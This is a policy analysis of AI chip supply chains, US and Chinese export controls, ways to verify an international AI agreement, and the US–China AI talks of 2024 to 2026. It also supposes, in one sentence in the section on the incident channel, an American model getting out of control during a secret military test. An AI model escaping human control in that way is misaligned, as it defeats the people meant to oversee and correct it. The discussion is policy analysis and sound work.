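A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and pays a foundry to make it. The foundry prints the design in many layers onto a wafer, a thin silicon disc. For the finest layers it uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A packaging plant then joins processor and memory into one unit.

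Most of these stages are chokepoints. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and has no rival of comparable scale in the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory.

This concentration lets outsiders count chips in more than one way. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory and the three memory makers have sold 6 million stacks. Nobody can have made more than a million such chips, whatever the designer or the foundry reports. Hiding 100,000 chips would also require hiding 600,000 stacks of memory, and the memory makers are in different countries from the foundry.

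Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the chips, though the organisation searched only for large sites.

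A chokepoint also gives its owner leverage. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, shows both uses and their limits. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents checked Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. These steps were possible because one American company had sold the chips. But the sales had already happened, and CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that they came to $12 billion. Nvidia's records also don't show whether a buyer later moves the chips elsewhere.

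### What the two governments restrict

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022. After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, to approved customers, and in January 2026 Washington began to consider applications one by one, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that records released by a House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, called the number delivered "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

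Part of the reason was that Beijing itself restricted imports. In August it allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each chip cost about $30,000, that is 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

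Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. Most exports of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

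The Commerce Department says in its press release (BIS 2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power abroad. The rule will also require overseas data centres to identify their users, so Washington will learn how much computing Chinese companies do abroad. An AI agreement would need similar records, but both governments would have to see them. If the rule succeeds, though, Chinese companies will do more of this work at home on Chinese chips, where Washington can't track it this way.

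China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's control list, 23 of them in AI, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. It would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and would also cover methods for designing AI chips with parts placed side by side or stacked in one package. Companies would face restrictions on deploying some models abroad but could still give foreigners online access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

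### What outsiders know about Chinese chips

Chinese companies are replacing Nvidia in their home market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected the two to dominate sales of AI servers there. By the autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu said its Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, though Huawei conceded in the same announcement that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is hard to measure (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Huawei also plans to have its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (Ma, *China's chip push gains momentum*, Global Times, 2026).

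Neither Huawei nor SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes its chips, publishes how many AI chips it produces. Outsiders used to be able to roughly estimate the maximum from supplies of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers had to buy abroad. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November 2026 no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume, but Huawei was shipping its own without saying who made it. Huawei may be using up foreign memory bought before Washington restricted those sales, in which case its output can't exceed what that stock allows. But if a Chinese factory has begun making the memory in quantity, that limit no longer applies, and foreigners might not find out for some time.

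### How many chips could go missing?

Suppose a country's foundries process 10,000 wafers of AI chips a month and get 30 good chips from each. In a year they make

$$10{,}000 \times 12 \times 30 = 3{,}600{,}000$$

chips. An outside estimate that is 5% too low misses 180,000 of them, more than enough for a cluster of 100,000. To rule out one hidden cluster of that size, the estimate would have to be within 2.8% of the truth. An error of 5% every year would also add up, to 360,000 missing chips after two years.

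The hardest number to estimate is the 30 working chips per wafer. A wafer might have room for 60 chips, of which half work, and foundries keep that fraction, the yield, secret. If outsiders knew the exact number of wafers but only that the yield was between 40% and 60%, their estimates would range from 2.88 million to 4.32 million chips. That gap of 1.44 million is eight times the error in the example.

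Missing chips don't necessarily amount to a hidden cluster. If two Chinese chips do the work of one Nvidia H100, the 180,000 missing chips equal 90,000 H100s. Those would draw at least 90 megawatts, and Huawei's chips have generally needed more electricity for the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site that big would be difficult to conceal, though they don't rule it out. How much the error matters depends on what the agreement forbids. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The missing chips could form more than 5,000 such groups, which satellites would not find.

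### Do export controls make an agreement more likely?

American export controls might help Washington get an agreement, because it could offer to lift them. But they also give China a reason to make its own chips, and once China makes enough, the offer no longer helps Washington. In a hypothetical case, China wants 100 units of computing power a year and can make 40 itself. Under strict controls, Chinese companies buy only Chinese chips, and output grows by 20 units a year. American chips would then fill a shortfall of 60 units in the first year, 40 in the second, 20 in the third and none in the fourth.

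If Washington had sold freely instead, Chinese output might have grown by only 5 units a year. In the fourth year China would have made 55 units and bought 45, so a threat to stop selling would still have mattered. But China would also have had 400 units of computing over the four years instead of 280. A government that expects those years to decide who leads in AI would choose controls, and one that wants lasting influence would sell.

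Farrell describes the American choice in similar terms in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. Biden administration officials expected AI to reach a point where the leader would gain a lasting advantage, which would outweigh the lost exports and leverage. Farrell doubted that such a point was near and judged in 2025 that the strategy was falling apart. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the officials' expectation looks more plausible than it did. But their strategy depended on winning a race. Christensen complained that Washington would keep the 2022 controls whatever China did, and such controls give Beijing no reason to sign an agreement.

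Events in 2026 suggest that selling freely to China would no longer restore much US leverage. Washington approved the sale of several hundred thousand H200s, but Beijing let in few of them. Chinese officials probably don't want their companies to rely on chips that Washington could cut off again, and Nvidia's unexplained halt in November is unlikely to have reassured them. Better chips or lithography machines would still be attractive because China can't yet make equivalents, but Washington is least willing to sell those.

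A clear advantage of selling chips under an agreement is that both governments would know how many there were. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if Washington could check how buyers use American chips, it could replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules and let American companies sell more. The chips would then be both the reward for signing and the easiest part of China's compute to verify.

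### Checking an agreement step by step

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the verification methods in eight proposals by purpose. Some track new chips, some find existing chips that a country hasn't declared, and some check that declared chips do only permitted work. The proposals focus most on the last of these, where separate chip industries matter less. The table marks the steps that rely on a shared supply chain.

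| Step | Needs a shared supply chain? |
|---|---|
| Countries declare their chips and data centres | No |
| A register follows each new chip from the factory | Yes, unless inspectors can enter the factories |
| Satellites and power records reveal undeclared sites | No |
| Inspectors visit declared sites | No |
| Chips record their own activity | Inspectors must trust the chipmaker |
| Separate devices measure what chips do | No, but two kinds of chip mean more work |
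| Inspectors rerun part of the work | Partly, because they need suitable chips |
| Staff report violations | No |

Declarations are not proof, but they give inspectors specific claims to check. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, companies report confidentially which large clusters they own and what they use them for. Ownership is the less sensitive of the two, though an adversary might use a list of data centres to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that kind of risk when they gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

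The chip register depends most on the supply chain. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and would later check the location of a random sample. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this feasible because so few companies make the chips and memory. They would halt production at any foundry that inspectors can't track, so SMIC would have to let inspectors in or close its AI production lines. They don't model how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement, which is the main difficulty once China has its own supply chain. According to the draft treaty, delay makes it more likely that the present bottlenecks will ease.

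Finding undeclared sites depends on their size, whoever made the chips:

- About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and need an array of cooling towers or large chillers, which looks odd on a fairly small building. Satellites can usually find such a site if nobody has tried to hide it.
- About 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.
- About 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks like any other.

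The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that threshold.

Inspectors at declared sites have to establish what the chips are doing. The draft treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Inspectors would start with continuous physical access, since the technology that could replace them isn't ready. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

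Inspectors might eventually get evidence from the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues describe chips that accept only approved system software and sign a certificate of each job, which shows inspectors the code and data behind a model without exposing the model. This would give inspectors the clearest view of any method, but a manufacturer could build in a way to fake the certificates. American inspectors would have little reason to trust a certificate from a Huawei chip. A shared supply chain would solve only half of this problem, because Chinese inspectors wouldn't trust Nvidia's certificates either. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market.

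Devices separate from the chip avoid some of that problem. Both governments could vet a simple sensor that measures a chip's electricity use, or a tap that records a sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would then check whether the measurements fit the declared work. The devices can be added to chips already in use, but they leave a margin of error, and the most thorough taps would need changes to the surrounding hardware, which engineers would have to make once for each country's chips.

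Inspectors can also rerun a random portion of a declared training run to see whether they get about the same result. They would want to use chips they control, and if those were Nvidia chips, a company that trained on Chinese chips would have to convert its code first. Inspectors could instead imitate the Chinese chip in software, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues thought this would take about 10,000 times as much computing.

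Verification methods that rely on people don't depend on who made the chips. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 in 2023, any of whom might have reported a violation or accidentally revealed one in an interview. As AI does more of the work, fewer people will know what a company is training, although staff who build and maintain data centres would still know something. People also matter for verifying rules that don't concern chips. The draft treaty restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such limits, in four groups, only one of which concerns the use of declared chips.

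### The easiest way to cheat

A country that wants to cheat will look for the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would notice a forbidden training run at a declared site 90% of the time but would find a secret site only 30% of the time, the country would build a secret site, and better sensors at declared sites would make no difference. For this reason, Baker and colleagues recommend several independent checks on every route.

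Losing chip records and some trade could together break an agreement that would survive either loss alone. Suppose chip records, satellites and informants each have an independent 40% chance of revealing a secret site. Together they have a 78% chance, which falls to 64% without chip records. In the repeated game from the section on trade ties, where a breach ends trade for good, an agreement needs a 62.5% chance of detection if trade is worth 30 a year, so it would just survive without chip records. If trade is worth only 25 a year, the agreement needs a 71% chance, so it would survive only with chip records.

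| Trade, per year | Detection needed | With chip records (78%) | Without them (64%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 62.5% | Holds | Holds |
| 25 | 71% | Holds | Fails |

In this example, the agreement survives either the loss of chip records or the fall in trade, but not both. The numbers are invented. Real verification methods also wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that hides its chips well probably also watches its employees closely. How much each lost method matters would therefore depend on which others fail with it.

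### Missiles from two separate industries

The strongest reason to think that separate industries needn't prevent verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries' missile industries had no suppliers in common, so neither government could learn anything from the other's purchases.

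The two governments relied on access instead. They exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors visited the sites to check the lists. Inspectors then watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles and could return to listed sites at short notice. For up to 13 years, American inspectors also stayed at the gate of a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors at the gate of one in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much the same. The Americans measured what came out of the gate, and from 1990 they could X-ray it.

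Inspectors could do something similar at a foundry. Foundries usually move wafers in boxes of 25, so 10,000 wafers a month fill 400 boxes, or about 13 a day. With 30 good chips per wafer, each box carries 750, and anyone building a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would have to get about 133 boxes past the inspectors. Inspection would be even easier at the packaging plant, where inspectors could count finished chips without knowing the yield. Koopmanschap and Barten think plants that make leading AI chips are too big and complex to build covertly, so for now a secret foundry is not a way to avoid these inspections.

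Limits on AI chips would be harder to verify than limits on missiles in some ways. The INF Treaty banned a class of weapon, so a single SS-20 found after the deadline would have proved a violation. Most AI chips would stay legal, so inspectors would have to account for millions of them and then check how they were being used. Foundries also make phone and car chips on some of the same equipment, so inspectors would need to know what was on each wafer.

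An inspector who spent months at SMIC would learn which foreign machines it depends on and perhaps where Huawei gets its memory. Washington could use that information to choose its next export controls, so Beijing has a good reason to refuse inspections. The missile inspections agreed in 1987 did not raise this problem, because neither superpower was trying to shut the other's missile factories by cutting off their parts. An agreement on chips would probably need a promise that inspectors' findings won't be used for export controls, and China would need some reason to believe it. China's own draft controls could be a further obstacle, because showing inspectors how a Chinese AI chip works might require an export licence.

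Beijing would also want to count American chips, and TSMC makes most of those in Taiwan. The INF Treaty partly solved a similar problem, because the five Western European countries that hosted American missiles agreed to let Soviet inspectors in. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could do the same for Chinese inspectors, although Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and would not want to sign an agreement with its government.

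The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which American intelligence had detected without inspectors. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

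## What the US–China AI talks of 2024 to 2026 show

US and Chinese officials have talked about AI since 2024, and the two countries' leaders have made a few promises, but they have agreed to nothing like the inspections that the INF Treaty required. Direct trade between the two countries fell sharply over the same period, so the talks are a small test of whether cooperation on AI depends on trade.

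### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and started no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American controls on AI chips.

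The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included specialists in AI safety. China's foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on AI. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady relations, as it had seen earlier climate talks.

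The Geneva talks went ahead even though trade relations were getting worse. On the same day, the Biden administration announced higher tariffs on about $18 billion of Chinese goods, including a 100% tariff on electric cars.

At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of them, since neither government had shown any wish to let software launch missiles. It also doesn't rule out AI that interprets radar signals and advises a leader who has ten minutes to respond. The governments had agreed to hold a second round of the Geneva talks but had not done so when Biden left office in January 2025.

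### A trade war and no AI dialogue, 2025

Trump's second administration showed little interest in reviving the talks. Geopolitechs notes that the administration's negotiations with China over AI were mostly about chips and export controls. At Busan in October 2025, Xi named AI as a field in which the two countries could cooperate. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) put first China's commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers. The leaders agreed to start a new AI dialogue more than six months after the trade truce.

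### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to start a dialogue between the governments. The White House had not yet formally announced it. Trump sounded unsure on Fox News, where he said he wanted "some guardrails" but thought it hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking".

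The economic results were more concrete. According to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*, China agreed to buy American farm products and Boeing jets. The governments also decided to set up a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, which would oversee trade in non-sensitive goods. They made no breakthrough on the tariff truce. Four months later, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders had signed nothing on AI.

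The two governments' dispute over technology continued throughout this period. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Such accusations make it harder to exchange testing methods, because a test that exposes a model's weaknesses could also help someone attack it.

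### Washington, September 2026

On 16 September Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. Four days later he met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. They focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

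Bessent proposed a channel for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The discussion did not cover export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). During Xi's state visit later that week, the two governments agreed to set up the channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

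*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ slightly in wording. The White House calls the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the technology. China calls it the AI Dialogue. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and China promised it "in" November.

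More importantly, nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If a criminal used a Chinese model that anyone can download to shut down an American hospital, Washington might want an explanation through the channel, while Beijing might consider it an ordinary crime. And if an American model got out of control during a secret military test, Washington would have a strong reason not to use the channel.

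A channel can be useful even if its terms are vague. The 1963 US–Soviet hotline agreement didn't define an emergency either, but it did specify the cable route and the equipment. The US and China have yet to publish comparable details for their AI channel.

They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News. *‘Under human control’* (2026), in The Business Times, reports that Xi urged safeguards during the visit to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new limits.

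### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The accounts of what they agreed on AI don't match:

- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that "we didn't get into the definition".
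- Bessent told CNBC a day later that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. This comes from a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
- Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the account on the Chinese government's website, has Xi calling for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It includes no agreement on guardrails or on military AI.

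These accounts are compatible, since Xi's words could cover both American claims. But "minimum guardrails" was Trump's description of a shared attitude, and the evidence for the military pledge is Bessent's account. That makes the pledge weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments published.

Bessent also first said that people should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, but later said that no major military operation should start without a person involved. If a commander approved an attack and drones then chose their own targets, that would break the first version of the pledge but comply with the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. The pledge would be very hard to verify, because an outsider watching a missile launch can't tell whether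 a person or a program gave the order.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He may have meant that the leaders' meeting would replace a session. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a separate session.

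### More talks, less trade

China's share of US goods imports fell from 13% in 2024 to 7.5% in early 2026. The two governments dealt formally with AI twice in 2024, not at all in 2025, and at three summits and the New York talks in 2026. They discussed AI most often in the year when China's share was lowest, which suggests that the volume of trade doesn't determine how willing they are to talk about AI.

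The timing does suggest some connection with trade, though. The AI talks lapsed in the year the two governments raised tariffs on each other, and resumed after the truce. Trade relations may therefore matter more than trade volumes. Copeland's theory that leaders care mainly about the trade they expect would explain this, because the truce and the Board of Trade gave both sides reason to expect the decline in trade to slow.

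The trade benefits on offer are modest, however. Under the Board of Trade, each country would cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. At the pace of early 2026, that is about a ninth of what the United States buys from China and more than a quarter of what it sells there. If Washington cut its tariffs on those goods by 10 percentage points, importers would pay about $3 billion less in duties each year. Alfaro and Chor estimate that American importers bear about 71% of a tariff, which implies that Chinese exporters would gain less than $1 billion directly, plus any gains from extra sales.

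ABC News gives farm products and holiday decorations as examples of the goods involved. Beijing would be very unlikely to restrict its AI industry in exchange for more trade in such goods. Avoiding another round of tariffs above 100% would be a bigger reward for China, though automation would gradually weaken the threat of those tariffs.

### Were the AI talks part of the trade bargain?

Treasury Secretary Bessent, who has spoken most about the AI talks, also negotiates on tariffs. China's commerce ministry places the September talks inside the trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two sides held their first AI dialogue during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations. The same round covered tariff cuts and an extension of the truce.

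AI does not appear to have been used as leverage in these negotiations. If it had been, progress on AI should have come with progress on trade, and one side should have made trade concessions to get something on AI. In Shenzhen, the leaders discussed AI guardrails and military AI but didn't finish the tariff deal. Chips would be the obvious thing to trade, but they were not part of the September talks, and Washington then announced tighter chip rules three days before Shenzhen.

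The record better fits a looser connection between trade and AI talks. Officials who already meet about tariffs can easily add AI to the agenda, which is consistent with the argument about habits and channels. But they went through seven rounds of trade talks before holding an AI dialogue in the eighth.

### Did Mythos bring them back?

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing about a month later. Bessent told CNBC in May that Mythos was a sudden jump in power and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He announced the planned protocol on non-state actors in the same interview.

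Trump had already announced after Busan that he would visit Beijing in 2026, so Mythos can't be the reason for the summit, but it may be why AI safety was on the agenda. The subjects of the later talks are also consistent with concern about a shared danger, since an incident channel and tests before a model's release would make little sense as ways to help exporters.

Fear of AI doesn't explain why the governments held no AI dialogue in 2025, when models were improving quickly. Trump also didn't sound frightened in May 2026, when he called AI "mostly a great thing". On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave other reasons for talking. He described the dialogue as part of building a stable relationship with the United States, as well as a way to spread AI's benefits, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Geopolitechs inferred similar aims for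 Beijing in Geneva.

### Talking because America is ahead

Bessent says the United States can talk because it leads in AI. If so, American interest in talks should fall as Chinese models catch up. In May he described China as "substantially behind", and in September he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers".

Bessent's explanation fits 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones in January and the administration showed little interest in talks. It doesn't fit 2026 if the lead is measured by test scores, because the talks resumed even though the best American model was only 2.7% ahead on the benchmark that Fudan University cites. Bessent could answer that the talks depend on whether American leaders believe they are ahead, and Trump did say in May that the country was leading "by a lot".

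But a lead can also be a reason to refuse limits. The Straits Times reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent told CNBC in November that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. So a lead might make Washington willing to talk about AI but less willing to restrict its own companies.

There is also a political reason to be cautious about Bessent's claim. An official who negotiates with a rival has to reassure critics at home that he isn't giving anything away, and saying that he negotiates from strength reassures them whether or not it is his real reason for talking. Some former American officials give a reason that doesn't depend on a US lead. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, they argue that the talks give Washington valuable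 insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities.

### The explanations side by side

The table compares the three explanations with what happened.

| Event | Trade bargaining | Shared danger | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI talks open as tariffs rise | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| 2025: AI talks lapse | Fits until Busan | Doesn't fit | Fits, after DeepSeek |
| May 2026: the leaders revive the talks | Fits, after a delay | Fits, soon after Mythos | Fits if beliefs matter more than test scores |
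| September 2026: AI talks take place inside trade talks | Fits | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| September 2026: chip controls stay out of the talks | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| November 2026: AI pledges without a tariff deal | Doesn't fit | Fits | No clear prediction |

The shared-danger explanation fits the talks best, but partly because it predicts so little. AI keeps getting more powerful, so almost any new talks can be taken as evidence for it. The trade explanation fails more often because it makes more specific predictions.

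A combination of these explanations is more plausible than any one alone. The truce gave officials and leaders regular occasions to meet, and Mythos probably helped turn those meetings towards AI safety. The American lead may have made the talks easier to defend in Washington, but it doesn't explain why China wanted them. China seems to have been willing to talk throughout.

### How much depends on Trump and Xi?

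Between Geneva and Shenzhen, trade fell, AI became much more capable, and the United States changed presidents. The evidence covers only one pair of countries and two and a half years of talks, so nobody can tell for certain which change mattered most.

The change of president may well have mattered more than the fall in trade. The Geneva talks lapsed when Trump replaced Biden, and the new ones have depended heavily on Trump's relationship with Xi. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which gives little reassurance about what would happen under their successors.

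Officials seem to be trying to make the relationship depend less on the two leaders. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press after the September summit that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. The AI channel could help if officials in both countries practise using it. Until then, a new president could abandon it as easily as Trump's administration dropped the Geneva talks.

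### Promises that cost little

None of these agreements limits what either country may build. Neither country gains much by cheating on an incident channel, so even a small benefit can sustain one, with or without trade.

Suppose the channel is worth 2 a year to each government and breaking the agreement would bring a one-off gain of 5. In the earlier repeated game, a cheater gives up 4 × 2 = 8, so the agreement holds without any trade. The more demanding AI agreement in that game needed trade worth at least 15 a year. The talks of 2024 to 2026 show that two rivals can set up a channel while their trade shrinks, but they are not evidence about whether the same rivals could sustain a limit on training.

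### The next test, in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. After the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain the truce, but Reuters reported that they appeared to have put off decisions on both the truce and the tariff cuts until Miami.

If the trade truce lapses and the AI dialogue continues, the case that shared danger motivates the dialogue will be much stronger. If the dialogue stops too, that would suggest it depended on the trade negotiations. A deal covering both trade and AI would be little evidence for either explanation, unless one government openly made a concession on tariffs or chips in return for a commitment on AI.
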